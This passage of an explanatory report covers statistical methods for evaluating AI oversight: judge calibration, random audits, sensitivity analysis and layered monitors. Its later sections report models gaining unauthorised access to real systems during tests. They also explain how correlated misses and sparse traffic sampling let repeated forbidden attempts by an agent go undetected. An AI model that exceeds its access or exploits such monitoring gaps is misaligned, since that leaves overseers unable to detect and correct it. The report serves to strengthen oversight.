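The same problem arises when a company measures a judge's error rates once and uses them to correct the scores of several agents. The judge may not know which agent it is grading, but agents differ in the length of their runs, the tools they use and the ways they fail. Ameur and colleagues derive the error that remains in the corrected score. For a fault rate, it is

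[θ × (TPR now − TPR in calibration) + (1 − θ) × (TNR in calibration − TNR now)] / (TPR + TNR − 1 in calibration)

In the example with obvious and subtle faults, this is 5% × (60% − 80%) / 0.8 = −1.25 points, the difference between the estimated 3.75% and the true 5%. A 1-point fall in the TNR would raise the estimate by almost as much, about 1.2 points, because 95% of the tasks are sound. When faults are rare, a small change in the false-alarm rate can shift the estimate as much as a large change in the share of faults caught.

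Ameur and colleagues tested a single calibration on four agents in a partly simulated benchmark. Even with the calibration rates known exactly, the corrected success rate for the worst-affected agent was off by 24.5 points on average. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true success rate only 1.6% of the time, and the method never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 attempts.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar failure with real models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Mistral Large, acting as the judge, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's: its TPR and TNR added up to 1.09 for Gemma and 1.38 for Qwen, where a coin flip would score 1. The raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared calibration enlarged the error, putting Gemma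 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19.

A separate calibration for each type of task can avoid this, but only for the types it covers. Ameur and colleagues simulate an agent for which calibration does not cover 20% of the tasks. Successes on the other 80% make up 44.5% of all tasks. The uncovered 20% could all fail or all succeed, so the overall success rate is between 44.5% and 64.5%. The same arithmetic applies to sessions that nobody read (see "Bounds that use the data alone"). The true rate in the simulation was 52.5%. Applying the judge's error rates from short runs to every task gave an estimate of 43.1%, which is below that range.

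Covering every type takes many labels. In another simulation, Ameur and colleagues divided tasks into 48 types by length, subject and use of tools. With 600 calibration labels, only 21% of the agent's tasks belonged to types with enough labels, and the estimates were off by an average of 18.8 points. With 4,800 labels, that share rose to 80%, but the average error was still 7.7 points.

### Random audits of the judge

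A random audit avoids the need to apply error rates measured in one setting to another. People label a random sample of the tasks the company wants to evaluate, and their labels are used to correct the judge's total. In the invented trial, suppose people check a random 1,000 of the 10,000 tasks in each arm.

| Audit (invented trial) | Without oversight | With oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Flags among all 10,000 tasks | 1,000 | 600 |
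| Missed faults in the audit | 10 | 12 |
| False alarms in the audit | 20 | 5 |
| Correction for all 10,000 tasks | −100 | +70 |
| Estimated faults | 900 | 670 |

Each audited task stands for ten tasks, so the correction adds ten faults for each missed fault and subtracts ten for each false alarm. The estimated fault rate falls from 9.0% to 6.7%, a reduction of 2.3 points, with a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 3.8. The assumption of equal errors gave a range of 4.0 to 5.2 points, so the audit is evidence against that assumption. Much of the fall in flags came from fewer false alarms.

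The judge's verdicts are still useful. The 2,000 human labels alone would give the same estimate of 2.3 points, but with an interval from about −0.1 to 4.7, which includes zero. The verdicts add information about the 18,000 unaudited tasks, and the audit corrects the judge's errors whatever their pattern.

Ameur and colleagues use a more refined version called augmented inverse-probability weighting. They predict each outcome from the judge's verdict and the features of the run, then correct the total using the audited tasks, each weighted by one divided by its chance of being audited. The estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, as long as every task has a known chance of being audited and no task's label is used to predict its own outcome.

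The company can therefore audit uncertain cases more often without biasing the result, though it may not gain much. In one simulation, auditing every task with the same probability gave a variance only about 8% higher than the best possible allocation did.

In the simulation with 48 types of task, a random audit of 12% of the agent's runs reduced the average error to between 1.8 and 2.0 points. In the simulation of three judges with shared errors, a 10% audit kept the average error between 0.6 and 1.0 points, while the method without human labels was off by as much as 3.4 points. These comparisons don't show how much labelling an audit saves, because Ameur and colleagues don't report how many runs made up the 12%. They recommend random audits as the default but say the approach still needs testing on real agents with live AI judges.

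*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that significance tests corrected with human labels kept their intended rate of false positives on real judge data. Fiedler got mixed results from a related correction that used separate human labels for each model. On the biology questions, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and the 95% interval started at 5.9, so it excluded the correct value.

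An audit also assumes that the human labels are correct. In the toxicity data, three human annotators each agreed with the expert decision on 84% to 86% of responses, only slightly more than GPT-4's 82%. An audit by annotators like these would measure the benefit as they judge it, and their errors could differ between tasks with and without oversight. Hiding from auditors which tasks had oversight would help, but it wouldn't make subtle faults easier to see. If experts check some of the auditors' labels, the company can apply the formulas for a and b to the auditors too.

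### Judges with bounded errors

Some recent methods also put limits on a judge's error rates but produce a single number instead of a range. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of human labels and a much larger set of judge labels. The human labels are used to set upper and lower limits on each of the judge's error rates. The method then finds the fault rate and error rates, within those limits, that together make all the labels most likely.

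The limits rule out implausibly high or low estimates of the judge's accuracy when there are only a few human labels. On real data about toxic comments and unsafe responses, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with standard corrections. A version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence reduced it by as much as 30% when human labels were scarce.

The risk is that the limits are wrong. Shen and colleagues use 75% intervals by default, so each can be expected to miss the true rate about a quarter of the time. They prove that, in a simplified case where each error rate is fixed at a single value, a wrong value causes a bias that collecting more labels won't remove. A wrong limit can also make the bounds from Chen, Rambachan and Tamer miss the true fault rate. But if the limits are right, those bounds are certain to contain it, apart from sampling error,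 whereas the single number is only a best guess within them.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, instead ask whether a fault rate is below a required threshold. Suppose the company wants to certify that fewer than 5% of tasks with oversight are faulty, and its judge has a TPR of 80% and a TNR of 97%. If exactly 5% of tasks were faulty, the judge would flag 6.85% of them all. The company therefore needs a flag rate far enough below 6.85% that chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

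How low the flag rate must be depends on how precisely the company knows its judge's two error rates. With 10,000 judged tasks and a 5% risk of wrongly certifying, the flag rate would have to be below 6.4% if the company knew both error rates exactly, and below 5.8% if it estimated them from 1,000 human labels that included 50 faults. The 6% flag rate in the invented trial would meet the first limit but not the second. Feng and colleagues also found in their experiments that having to estimate the judge's error rates made certification much harder.

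Both methods assume that the human-labelled outputs and the judged outputs come from the same source. A company that calibrates its judge only on tasks without oversight can't rely on either method for tasks with oversight, so it needs human labels from both arms.

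## How far an assumption can fail

A company that can't assign review at random has to assume something about how its staff choose tasks, and the assumption will rarely be exactly right. Sensitivity analysis recomputes a conclusion while relaxing an assumption by measured amounts. The breakdown value is the smallest failure of the assumption at which the conclusion no longer holds.

In *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017), Masten and Poirier trace the idea of a breakdown point to Jerome Cornfield and colleagues, who asked in 1959 how closely a hidden trait would have to be tied to smoking to explain smokers' higher rate of lung cancer if smoking did no harm. Joel Horowitz and Manski gave the first formal definition in 1995.

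### From no hidden difference to the worst case

In the running example, the benefit is exactly 5 points if reviewed and unreviewed tasks would do equally well under the same treatment. With no assumptions, it is between −56 and +44 points. Tightening a limit on the hidden difference between the two groups narrows this range toward 5 points.

Let d be the most, in percentage points, by which the groups could differ in how often they would end well under the same treatment. Then:

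- Without review, the reviewed tasks would have ended well between 90 − d and 90 + d percent of the time.
- With review, the unreviewed tasks would end well between 95 − d and 95 + d percent of the time.

If staff reviewed everything, the rate would be

(40% × 95) + (60% × (95 ± d)) = 95 ± 0.6d

and if they reviewed nothing, it would be

(60% × 90) + (40% × (90 ± d)) = 90 ± 0.4d

The lowest benefit is (95 − 0.6d) − (90 + 0.4d) = 5 − d, and the highest is 5 + d. These formulas hold for d up to 5. Beyond that, the range widens more slowly, because no rate can exceed 100%.

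| Largest hidden difference, d (invented example) | Lowest benefit | Highest benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5 | +5 |
| 2 | +3 | +7 |
| 5 | 0 | +10 |
| 10 | −5 | +12 |
| 20 | −11 | +16 |
| 95 | −56 | +44 |

The conclusion "review helps on average" has a breakdown value of 5. Stronger conclusions have lower breakdown values, so if review has to add 3 points to be worth doing, the value is 2.

The breakdown value also has sampling error, because it is calculated from an estimated gap. Masten and Poirier recommend a one-sided lower limit, since the aim is to learn which failures of the assumption the conclusion would survive. For the company's 10,000 tasks, the 95% lower limit is about 4.1 points.

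Here the breakdown value equals the raw gap, so it adds nothing to the data, but it does show what a sceptic has to believe. If review did nothing for the reviewed tasks, 95% of them would have ended well anyway. Then 800 of the 10,000 tasks would have failed without review, and staff picked 200 of those (25%) for review, compared with 3,800 of the other 9,200 (41%). A manager who knows the staff can consider whether they avoid troublesome tasks to that extent.

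### Rosenbaum's Gamma

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum describes hidden bias by its effect on who gets the treatment. His method often starts from matched pairs. In a new invented example, the company pairs each reviewed task with an unreviewed one of the same type and length. In most pairs, both tasks end the same way, and the standard test (McNemar's) ignores these pairs. In the other 60, one task ends well and the other has a serious fault. The reviewed task is the one that ends well in 42 of them.

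If review has no effect on any task, and both tasks in a pair were equally likely to be reviewed, each of the 60 results is a coin flip. The chance of 42 or more in favour of review is then about 0.13%.

Gamma (Γ) limits how much the odds of review can differ between two tasks in a pair. At Γ = 1 the odds are equal, and at Γ = 2 one task may have twice the odds of the other. In the worst case, the task that was going to end well anyway always has the higher odds, so the probability that it is the one reviewed is Γ / (1 + Γ). The company can redo the test with this probability in place of 50%.

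| Γ (invented example) | Worst-case probability in each pair | Chance of 42 or more out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.13% |
| 1.2 | 55% | 1.1% |
| 1.4 | 58% | 4.3% |
| 1.45 | 59% | 5.6% |
| 2 | 67% | 35% |

The chance passes 5% at a Γ of about 1.43, a changepoint that *Sharpening the Rosenbaum Sensitivity Bounds to Address Concerns About Interactions* (2020) calls the sensitivity value. A result that looks overwhelming under coin flips fails the usual test if staff lean towards the sounder task in each pair by about 59 to 41. Published results can be just as fragile. *Complex Discontinuity Designs Using Covariates* (2020) found that pupils in Chile who repeated a school year were less likely to repeat another later, a conclusion that held for Γ up to 1.34.

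Rosenbaum's test checks whether review has any effect, so a changepoint of Γ = 1.43 does not indicate the size of the benefit. The changepoint also depends on the number of pairs. If 420 of 600 pairs favoured review, which is the same 70% share, it would be about 2.0. At that share, it cannot exceed 70/30, or about 2.3, however many pairs there are.

Γ also has to cover the most biased pair, a problem that *Sensitivity Analysis for matched pair analysis of binary data* (2017) addresses by proposing a measure of average bias. Suppose staff always review a task if the customer has threatened to sue. In a pair where only one task has such a customer, the odds of review differ without limit, so no value of Γ is large enough. *Sensitivity Analysis for Quantiles of Hidden Biases in Matched Observational Studies* (2023) instead limits the bias in most pairs and leaves the rest unlimited. If the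 company sets no limit for 4 of its 60 pairs, the worst case is that all 4 are among the 42 that favour review. Then 38 of the remaining 56 pairs favour review, and the result holds for a Γ of up to about 1.3 in those pairs.

### The E-value

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduced a measure called the E-value, which is based on ratios of risks. In the running example, faults occur in 10% of unreviewed tasks and 5% of reviewed ones, a ratio of 2. A hidden trait could produce this ratio only if it is related both to faults and to review. Let F be the most by which the trait multiplies the risk of a fault, and R the most by which its frequency differs between the two groups, also as a ratio. The trait can then inflate the observed ratio by a factor of at most

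B = F × R / (F + R − 1)

Suppose vague instructions make a fault four times as likely and are twice as common among the unreviewed tasks as among the reviewed ones. Then B = 8 / 5 = 1.6, and the true ratio is at least 2 / 1.6 = 1.25, so review would still prevent at least a fifth of faults.

The E-value is the strength that F and R would both need to explain away the whole ratio (RR):

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 2 + √2, or about 3.4

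To account for the company's result, a hidden trait weaker than 3.4 on one count would have to be stronger than 3.4 on the other. VanderWeele and Ding also advise reporting the E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to "no effect", which here is a ratio of about 1.7, with an E-value of 2.8.

E-values and p-values measure different things. VanderWeele and Ding compare two published findings on breastfeeding. For ovarian cancer, the ratio was 0.5, the E-value 3.4 and the p-value 0.006. For childhood leukaemia, the ratio was 0.80, the E-value 1.8 and the p-value below 0.001. Chance was a less likely explanation for the leukaemia result than for the ovarian cancer result, but a fairly weak hidden trait could have produced the leukaemia result.

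The E-value also depends on which outcome the company counts. If it counts tasks that end well, the ratio is 95 / 90, or about 1.06, and the E-value is 1.3. The two E-values are consistent because the same trait has a smaller relative effect on successes than on faults. A trait that raises the fault rate from 5% to 17% multiplies faults by 3.4 but divides successes by only 1.14. A vendor could therefore make a result from the same records look robust or fragile by choosing which outcome to count.

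### The dispute over E-values

The formula uses only the observed ratio, with no information about which hidden traits are likely or how common they are. Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, show what can go wrong, using records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients. They looked at whether patients who had taken certain anti-inflammatory painkillers were more likely to get a psychiatric diagnosis later. In a simulation, they treated 14 recorded traits as the only sources of bias, then hid some of them.

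With all 14 traits hidden, the observed ratio was 1.24 and the true one 1.15, a bias of 7%. The E-value was 1.79, but the hidden traits had a strength of about 10 for painkiller use and 261 for psychiatric diagnoses. With these strengths, the formula for B gave a useless lower bound of 0.13 on the true ratio. The strengths are so large because they are based on comparing the most extreme combinations of traits, however few patients have them. Controlling for the five most influential traits brought the bias below 1%, but the lower bound stayed below 1 until Sjölander and Greenland had controlled for 11.

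A high E-value can give false reassurance, because many modest traits may together exceed it. Traits that exceed a low E-value may produce very little bias, so a low value can also cause false alarm.

Researchers also seem to read E-values loosely. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020) surveyed 87 papers containing 516 E-values. The median E-value was 1.88 where researchers thought hidden traits had probably affected their results, and 1.82 where they thought this unlikely. *Geotemporospatial and causal inferential epidemiological overview and survey of USA cannabis* treats 1.25 as the usual threshold for a potentially causal effect. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, note that the E-value's inventors never set a cut-off.

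VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur (2019), in *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value*, accept that the E-value only re-expresses the observed ratio, but argue that this is useful because few readers can do the conversion in their heads. When there are many hidden traits, they argue that only the strength left after adjusting for recorded traits matters. A cruder version of the hidden traits, such as income bands instead of exact incomes, might also remove nearly all the bias while having much lower strengths. If hidden traits could plausibly raise the risk fivefold even after adjustment, they think researchers should probably look for better data.

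Sjölander and Greenland doubt that anyone can guess the strength of an imaginary, simplified version of unrecorded traits. They also reject the advice to abandon the data, because strengths far above five produced little bias in their simulation. Both sides accept the E-value when the worry is a single known trait missing from the records. The limit d is easier to defend for a company worried about dozens of vague differences between tasks, because it restricts the hidden difference rather than the traits behind it.

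### Before-and-after comparisons

A company may introduce review in some teams and leave the others as they were. In this invented example, review starts in April.

| Fault rate (invented example) | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that get review in April | 12% | 12% | 12% | 7% |
| Other teams | 10% | 9% | 9% | 8% |
| Difference, in points | 2 | 3 | 3 | −1 |

The difference between the teams fell by 4 points in April. Economists would take this as the benefit for the reviewed teams if they assumed parallel trends, meaning that both sets of teams would have changed by the same amount without review. The trends weren't parallel between January and February, when the difference changed by 1 point.

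Researchers often test for such drifts and go ahead if they find no significant one. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) explains why this is weak evidence. A test with few data can easily miss a drift, and trends that were parallel may not stay so. For example, boys and girls grow at the same rate until about 13, when their heights diverge, so comparing their growth before and after that age could wrongly attribute the divergence to bar mitzvahs. Whether trends are parallel also depends on the scale. If the other teams' fault rate halves from 10% to 5%, teams that started at 20% should fall to 15% if trends are parallel in percentage points, but to 10% if they are parallel in ratios.

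*A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2022) replaces the assumption with a limit. The drift from one period to the next after the change can be at most M̄ times the largest drift before it. The largest earlier drift here is 1 point, so the benefit in April is between 4 − M̄ and 4 + M̄ points. This range reaches zero when M̄ is 4, which is the breakdown ratio. Rambachan and Roth suggest M̄ = 1 as a natural benchmark when there are about as many periods before the change as after it, which would give a range of 3 to 5 points for April.

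The limit applies to each step, so drifts can add up. If the difference between the teams is still −1 in May, the range for May is 4 ± 2M̄ and the breakdown ratio falls to 2. By July the ratio is 1. The company can therefore be more confident that review helped at first than that it is still helping.

A high ratio may also mean that the earlier months were unusually calm. If the largest earlier drift had been 0.1 points, the ratio would have been 40, but it would have been based on only two drifts, because the company has only three earlier months. These invented figures leave out sampling error, which Rambachan and Roth's confidence intervals include. *High Volume Low Complexity Surgical Hubs in England* (2026), on whether specialised surgical centres make doctors more productive, used their method and found a breakdown ratio of about 0.06, which means that a later drift only 6% as large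 as the largest earlier one would be enough for the interval to include zero.

Rambachan and Roth offer a different limit for cases where the teams were already moving apart steadily. Suppose the difference between them had grown by 1 point every month. On that trend, it would have grown by another point in April, so a 4-point fall implies a benefit of 5 points. If the company allows that April's growth without the method could have differed from the trend by up to 2 points, the benefit is between 3 and 7 points.

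### Relaxing two assumptions together

The dial in the running example uses one limit, d, for two different unknowns. The company might be fairly sure how the groups compare without review, but much less sure how they compare with it. Call the limit on the hidden difference without review d₀ and the limit with review d₁. The lowest benefit is then

5 − 0.4d₀ − 0.6d₁

as long as d₀ is no more than 10. Above 10 it has no further effect, because the reviewed tasks can't do better than 100% without review.

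| Hidden difference without review, d₀ (invented example) | Value of d₁ at which the lowest benefit reaches zero |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 5.0 |
| 10 or more | 1.7 |

These pairs lie on what Masten and Poirier call the breakdown frontier, the boundary between combinations of assumptions that support a conclusion and those that don't. Along the frontier, allowing 3 more points of difference without review means allowing 2 fewer with it. If d₁ is below 1.7, no difference without review can overturn the conclusion.

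Testing assumptions one at a time can make a result look more robust than it is. The conclusion holds for any value of d₀ when d₁ = 0, and it holds for d₁ = 8 when d₀ = 0. But it fails when d₀ and d₁ are both 8, where the lowest benefit is −3 points.

Masten and Poirier apply the method to the wages of young people in northern Uganda, some of whom had been child soldiers. They relax the assumption that soldiering was as good as random and the assumption that each person would hold the same rank in the wage distribution with or without it. The second assumption doesn't matter for the average effect, but it does affect estimates of how many people gained or lost. Weak enough conclusions still held when both assumptions were relaxed at once. Some stronger ones held up fairly well when ranks could change, but not necessarily when soldiering was less than random. The same distinction applies in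 oversight between the average benefit of review and the share of tasks it rescues.

*A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) draws a frontier for before-and-after comparisons by relaxing parallel trends together with the assumption that nobody reacts before the change takes effect. Teams that hear in March that review starts in April might break the second assumption by tidying up early.

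### Judging whether a breakdown value is large

The company cannot tell from a breakdown value of 5 points how likely a 5-point hidden difference is. To judge that, it needs some idea of how large hidden differences tend to be.

Benchmarking uses the traits in the company's records to estimate how much an unrecorded trait could matter. The analyst leaves out one recorded trait at a time and sees how much the result changes. Suppose that adjusting the 5-point gap for the type of task, its length and the number of tools leaves 4 points. The adjusted gap is 4.8 points without type, 4.1 without length and 4.0 without tools. Leaving out type changes the result the most, by 0.8 points, so an unrecorded trait would have to matter five times as much as type to bring the gap to zero.

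*Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (2025), which describes work at Booking.com, combines benchmarking with the robustness value, the share of the remaining variation in both treatment and outcome that a hidden trait would have to explain to overturn a result. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) compares such values with recorded traits. In one example, a hidden trait would have to be twice as strong as age to overturn the result. When no single recorded trait is an obvious benchmark, *Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes* (2025) suggests leaving out every possible pair of traits, then every possible three, and so on, to find how many could be missing before a typical set would overturn the result.

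A benchmark's reliability depends on what the company has recorded. If the records include nothing that staff care about when they choose tasks, every recorded trait will look weak and every result will look robust. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) says that benchmarking can't rule out hidden bias and is most useful when researchers already have a good idea of which kinds of trait matter.

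Another approach is to name a possible confounder and use other data to estimate its strength. *Causality or confounding?* did this for the link between ultra-processed food and weight gain, and found several traits that might be strong enough to explain it. A tendency to overeat was strongly enough related to weight gain, but there weren't enough data on how it related to diet. A company that has asked its staff how they choose could record the factors they mention for a few hundred tasks in each group.

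The company could also measure part of the hidden difference. Suppose staff choose another 4,000 tasks next month, and 1,000 of them, picked at random, skip review. If 92% of those end well, compared with 90% of the tasks that staff didn't choose, the hidden difference without review is about 2 points, with a margin of about 2 points either way. On the frontier, d₁ can be as high as 7 if that difference is 2 points, and as high as 5.7 if it is 4 points. The company would then have to guess only how the unchosen tasks would do with review, and it could measure that too by reviewing a random sample of them.

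## Several layers of oversight

So far the company has relied on one oversight method at a time. It could combine methods, for example by adding an automated monitor to human review, in the hope that each catches what the other misses. Testing each method separately doesn't show how often that happens.

### Two checks

Suppose 100 tasks each contain a serious fault. In separate tests, a monitor misses 20 of these faults and human reviewers miss 10. Together, the two checks miss at most 10 faults, because the reviewers miss only 10. They miss none if the monitor catches all 10 of those. Their combined miss rate is therefore between 0% and 10%.

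These limits are the Fréchet bounds. For two checks with miss rates p and q,

lowest joint miss rate = p + q − 100%, or zero if that is negative

highest joint miss rate = the smaller of p and q

The lowest possible share of faults that both checks miss is above zero only if the checks are so poor that their miss rates add up to more than 100%. If the monitor missed 70% of faults and reviewers missed 60%, both would miss at least 30% of faults.

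If the misses were independent, the monitor would be as likely to miss the 10 faults the reviewers miss as any others, and the joint miss rate would be 20% × 10% = 2%.

Adding the monitor to human review therefore lowers the share of faults missed by 0 to 10 percentage points, or by 8 points if the misses are independent. Adding human review to the monitor lowers it by 10 to 20 points, because reviewers catch more faults than the monitor does. If 10% of tasks contain a fault and the company fixes every fault it catches, adding the monitor to human review raises the share of tasks that end well by at most 1 percentage point.

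A second check can also add false alarms. If the monitor flags 3% of sound tasks and reviewers flag 2%, together they flag between 3% and 5%. The monitor could create extra work without catching anything new.

All these figures assume that each check performs as well in combination as it did alone. That may be wrong if reviewers read less carefully because they know a monitor has already passed the task.

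### Measured overlap between models

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split the joint miss rate into two parts:

joint miss rate = p × q + ρ × √(p(1 − p)) × √(q(1 − q))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two checks' misses. The first term is the joint miss rate under independence, and the second is the effect of correlation. In the invented example, the joint miss rate is 2% + (12% × ρ), so a correlation of 0.3 raises it to 5.6%. At a correlation of only about 0.67, the rate reaches its maximum of 10%, and the monitor catches nothing that reviewers miss.

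Gorbett and colleagues measured this overlap for 15 models from five families, using claims from five datasets. Two models judged each claim separately, and a joint miss occurred when both accepted a false claim. The researchers took each model's verdict both from its yes-or-no answer and from a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise true claims from the model's internal activity. They adjusted the cut-offs so that both methods accepted the same share of claims.

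| Share of false claims | Expected if independent | Added by correlation | Accepted by both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models' own answers | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| Probes | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |

Joint misses fell almost entirely because the probes were more accurate, since the part due to correlation hardly changed. On average, the less accurate probe in a pair exposed only about 40% of the other's errors.

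Choosing models from different families helped little. It reduced the correlation between probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint misses fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation also fell, but joint misses rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, partly because some models from other families were less accurate. The joint miss rate varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so a company would learn more by testing its own pair than by checking who made the models.

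*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives another reason not to rely on models coming from different developers. On one set of questions, when a Google model and a model from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same answer more than 99% of the time, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. More accurate models also tended to agree more on their errors.

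These experiments tested models on fixed claims and questions. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more strongly correlated when one model checks another's work, which is the usual arrangement in oversight.

### Three or more checks

With three checks, even knowing the overlap between every pair isn't enough to determine how many faults all three miss. In both invented cases below, each check misses 20 of 100 faults, and each pair shares 5 misses.

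| Faults (invented example) | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by all three checks | 50 | 55 |
| Missed by exactly one check | 45 | 30 |
| Missed by exactly two checks | 0 | 15 |
| Missed by all three checks | 5 | 0 |

In case A, any two of the checks catch as many faults as all three. In case B, the three checks together catch every fault. A company that recorded only the miss rates for each check and each pair couldn't tell which case it was in.

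In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) proves that this problem arises for any group of three or more models, and shows that it matters in practice. All 67 models in one test failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted only about 2.3%. With so few shared failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%, but even the low end is above the prediction. The models were solving problems rather than checking work, but the same arithmetic applies to oversight, because if every check passes a fault, combining the verdicts differently won't reveal it.

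### Counting joint misses

The company can narrow the range by running both checks on the same known faults and recording the result for each fault. If both miss 4 of the 100 faults in the first example, adding the monitor to human review lowers the miss rate by 6 percentage points. Some of the faults need to come from outside the checks' own records, which omit every fault that both checks missed. The company could plant faults or have experts search a random sample of tasks. The experts' labels need to be accurate, because if an expert labels a sound task as faulty, two checks that correctly pass it will both appear to have missed a fault.

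If staff review every task that the monitor passes, the company can already measure what review adds by counting the confirmed faults that reviewers find in those tasks. But the company can't tell from this count how many faults remain.

We can estimate how many faults both checks miss from the overlap in what they catch, if we assume that their misses are independent. Suppose the monitor caught 80 faults and reviewers caught 90, including 72 that the monitor also caught, for a total of 98 different faults. The monitor caught 80% of the faults that reviewers found, so under independence its 80 catches are 80% of all faults. That implies 100 faults in total, 2 of which both checks missed. But the records would be the same if both had missed another 200 subtle faults.

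A random audit of the tasks that passed both checks avoids this assumption. If 9,000 tasks passed both checks, and experts find 2 faults in a random 1,000 of them, the estimate is 18 faults that both checks missed. This estimate is very imprecise because the audit found so few faults.

Anthropic's search for security incidents shows why agreement between two searches can be weak evidence. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests mistakenly connected to the internet. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. In August, while preparing data for the outside evaluator METR, Anthropic noticed that the scan had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same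 four incidents, with no others as severe.

The wider scan is reassuring about transcripts that the earlier search never covered, but less so about incidents that are hard to recognise. Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it ran the wider scan, and both scans relied partly on AI, so they may have missed the same things. A test with planted incidents that the scan's designers had not seen would be stronger evidence.

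### Finding shared errors without labels

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove that some joint misses exist without knowing which claims are true. They used pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so if two models each accept both, they have made the same error.

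The rate at which both models accept two contradictory claims is a lower bound on the rate of joint misses. In the researchers' example, two models judge 100 pairs of claims and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim, so the joint miss rate must be at least 6%. In the other 4, both reject the true claim, and without labels these answers can't be distinguished from correct ones.

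Gorbett and colleagues prove that the verdicts alone can't support a higher lower bound. The method also works worst for models that give consistent answers, because their wrong answers are usually consistent too. A result of zero therefore doesn't show that two checks share no errors.

### Repeated attempts

Repetition raises the same question of dependence. Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden action ten times, and a monitor has a 30% chance of detecting each attempt. If the detections are independent, the chance of catching at least one is

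1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97%

If the monitor detects either all ten attempts or none, the chance of catching at least one is only 30%. It can't be lower, because each attempt alone has a 30% chance of being caught. Without an assumption about dependence, it could also be as high as 100%, which would happen if the monitor caught exactly three attempts in every series of ten.

Partial correlation between the outcomes of repeated attempts can limit detection nearly as much as full correlation. Suppose two kinds of forbidden action are equally common, and the monitor detects 60% of attempts at one kind and none at the other. The average detection rate is still 30%. If each agent repeats only one kind, the monitor catches about half of the agents after ten attempts each, and still only half after a thousand.

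Whether repetition helps depends on why the monitor misses attempts. If a separate random draw gives each session a 30% chance of being read, and the monitor recognises every attempt it reads, the detections are independent. If it reads every session but recognises only some kinds of attempt, it will probably miss similar attempts repeatedly. When Yang, Hou and Yang had a model vote repeatedly on the same comparisons, its errors were sometimes almost perfectly correlated.

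### The chain in Claim 5.1

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, relies partly on repeated attempts. Its Claim 5.1 concerns reversible threats from AI used inside the company, other than models holding back effort across many tasks. It concludes that catastrophic harm from these threats is "likely to be mitigated" if the misalignment behind them is already known or appears only in certain contexts. The argument has four steps:

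- A model acting in a harmful way would probably make several attempts.
- Many of those attempts would occur on monitored surfaces, the parts of the company's systems that its monitoring covers.
- The monitoring would detect at least one of them.
- The company would then be likely to mitigate the harm.

The probability that all four steps hold is the product of each step's probability given that the earlier steps held. If each of these is 90%, the product is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The steps need not be independent, because the conditional probabilities already account for any dependence.

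The calculation changes if the company measures each step separately. Suppose each of the four steps holds in 90% of all cases. If no two steps fail in the same case, the chain fails in 40% of cases and holds in 60%. If all four fail in the same cases, the chain holds in 90%. Without assumptions about how the failures overlap, the chain could therefore hold in anywhere from 60% to 90% of cases. Overlapping failures are good for a chain, which needs every step to work, but bad for layers of oversight, where one successful check is enough.

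Even this range requires all four rates to describe the same set of cases. A detection rate from a test on simple planted faults can't be combined with a coverage rate for the company's ordinary traffic. The chain gives only a lower bound on the chance of mitigation, since the company might also catch a model that made a single attempt.

The third step is sensitive to dependence between attempts. Suppose ten attempts occur on monitored surfaces, each with a 30% chance of detection, and the other three steps each have a conditional probability of 90%. The chain has a 71% chance of holding if the detections are independent, but only 22% if either all ten attempts are detected or none are.

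The second and third steps are also hard to separate, because a monitor may read only a sample of the traffic on a monitored surface. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report's security content, lists sampling rates from 100% for one type of internal traffic to 0.02% for another. With a random 5% sample, a monitor has about a 40% chance of reading at least one of ten attempts, and it may fail to recognise an attempt it reads. A company would greatly overstate its chance of catching at least one if it counted all ten as monitored and then applied a detection rate measured on transcripts the monitor had read.

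Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that misaligned behavior is as likely to be caught at least once as the argument requires. He questions whether dangerous misalignment would look different from the kinds Anthropic already detects and tolerates. If it didn't, people who dismissed one warning would probably dismiss similar ones, so further attempts would add little protection.

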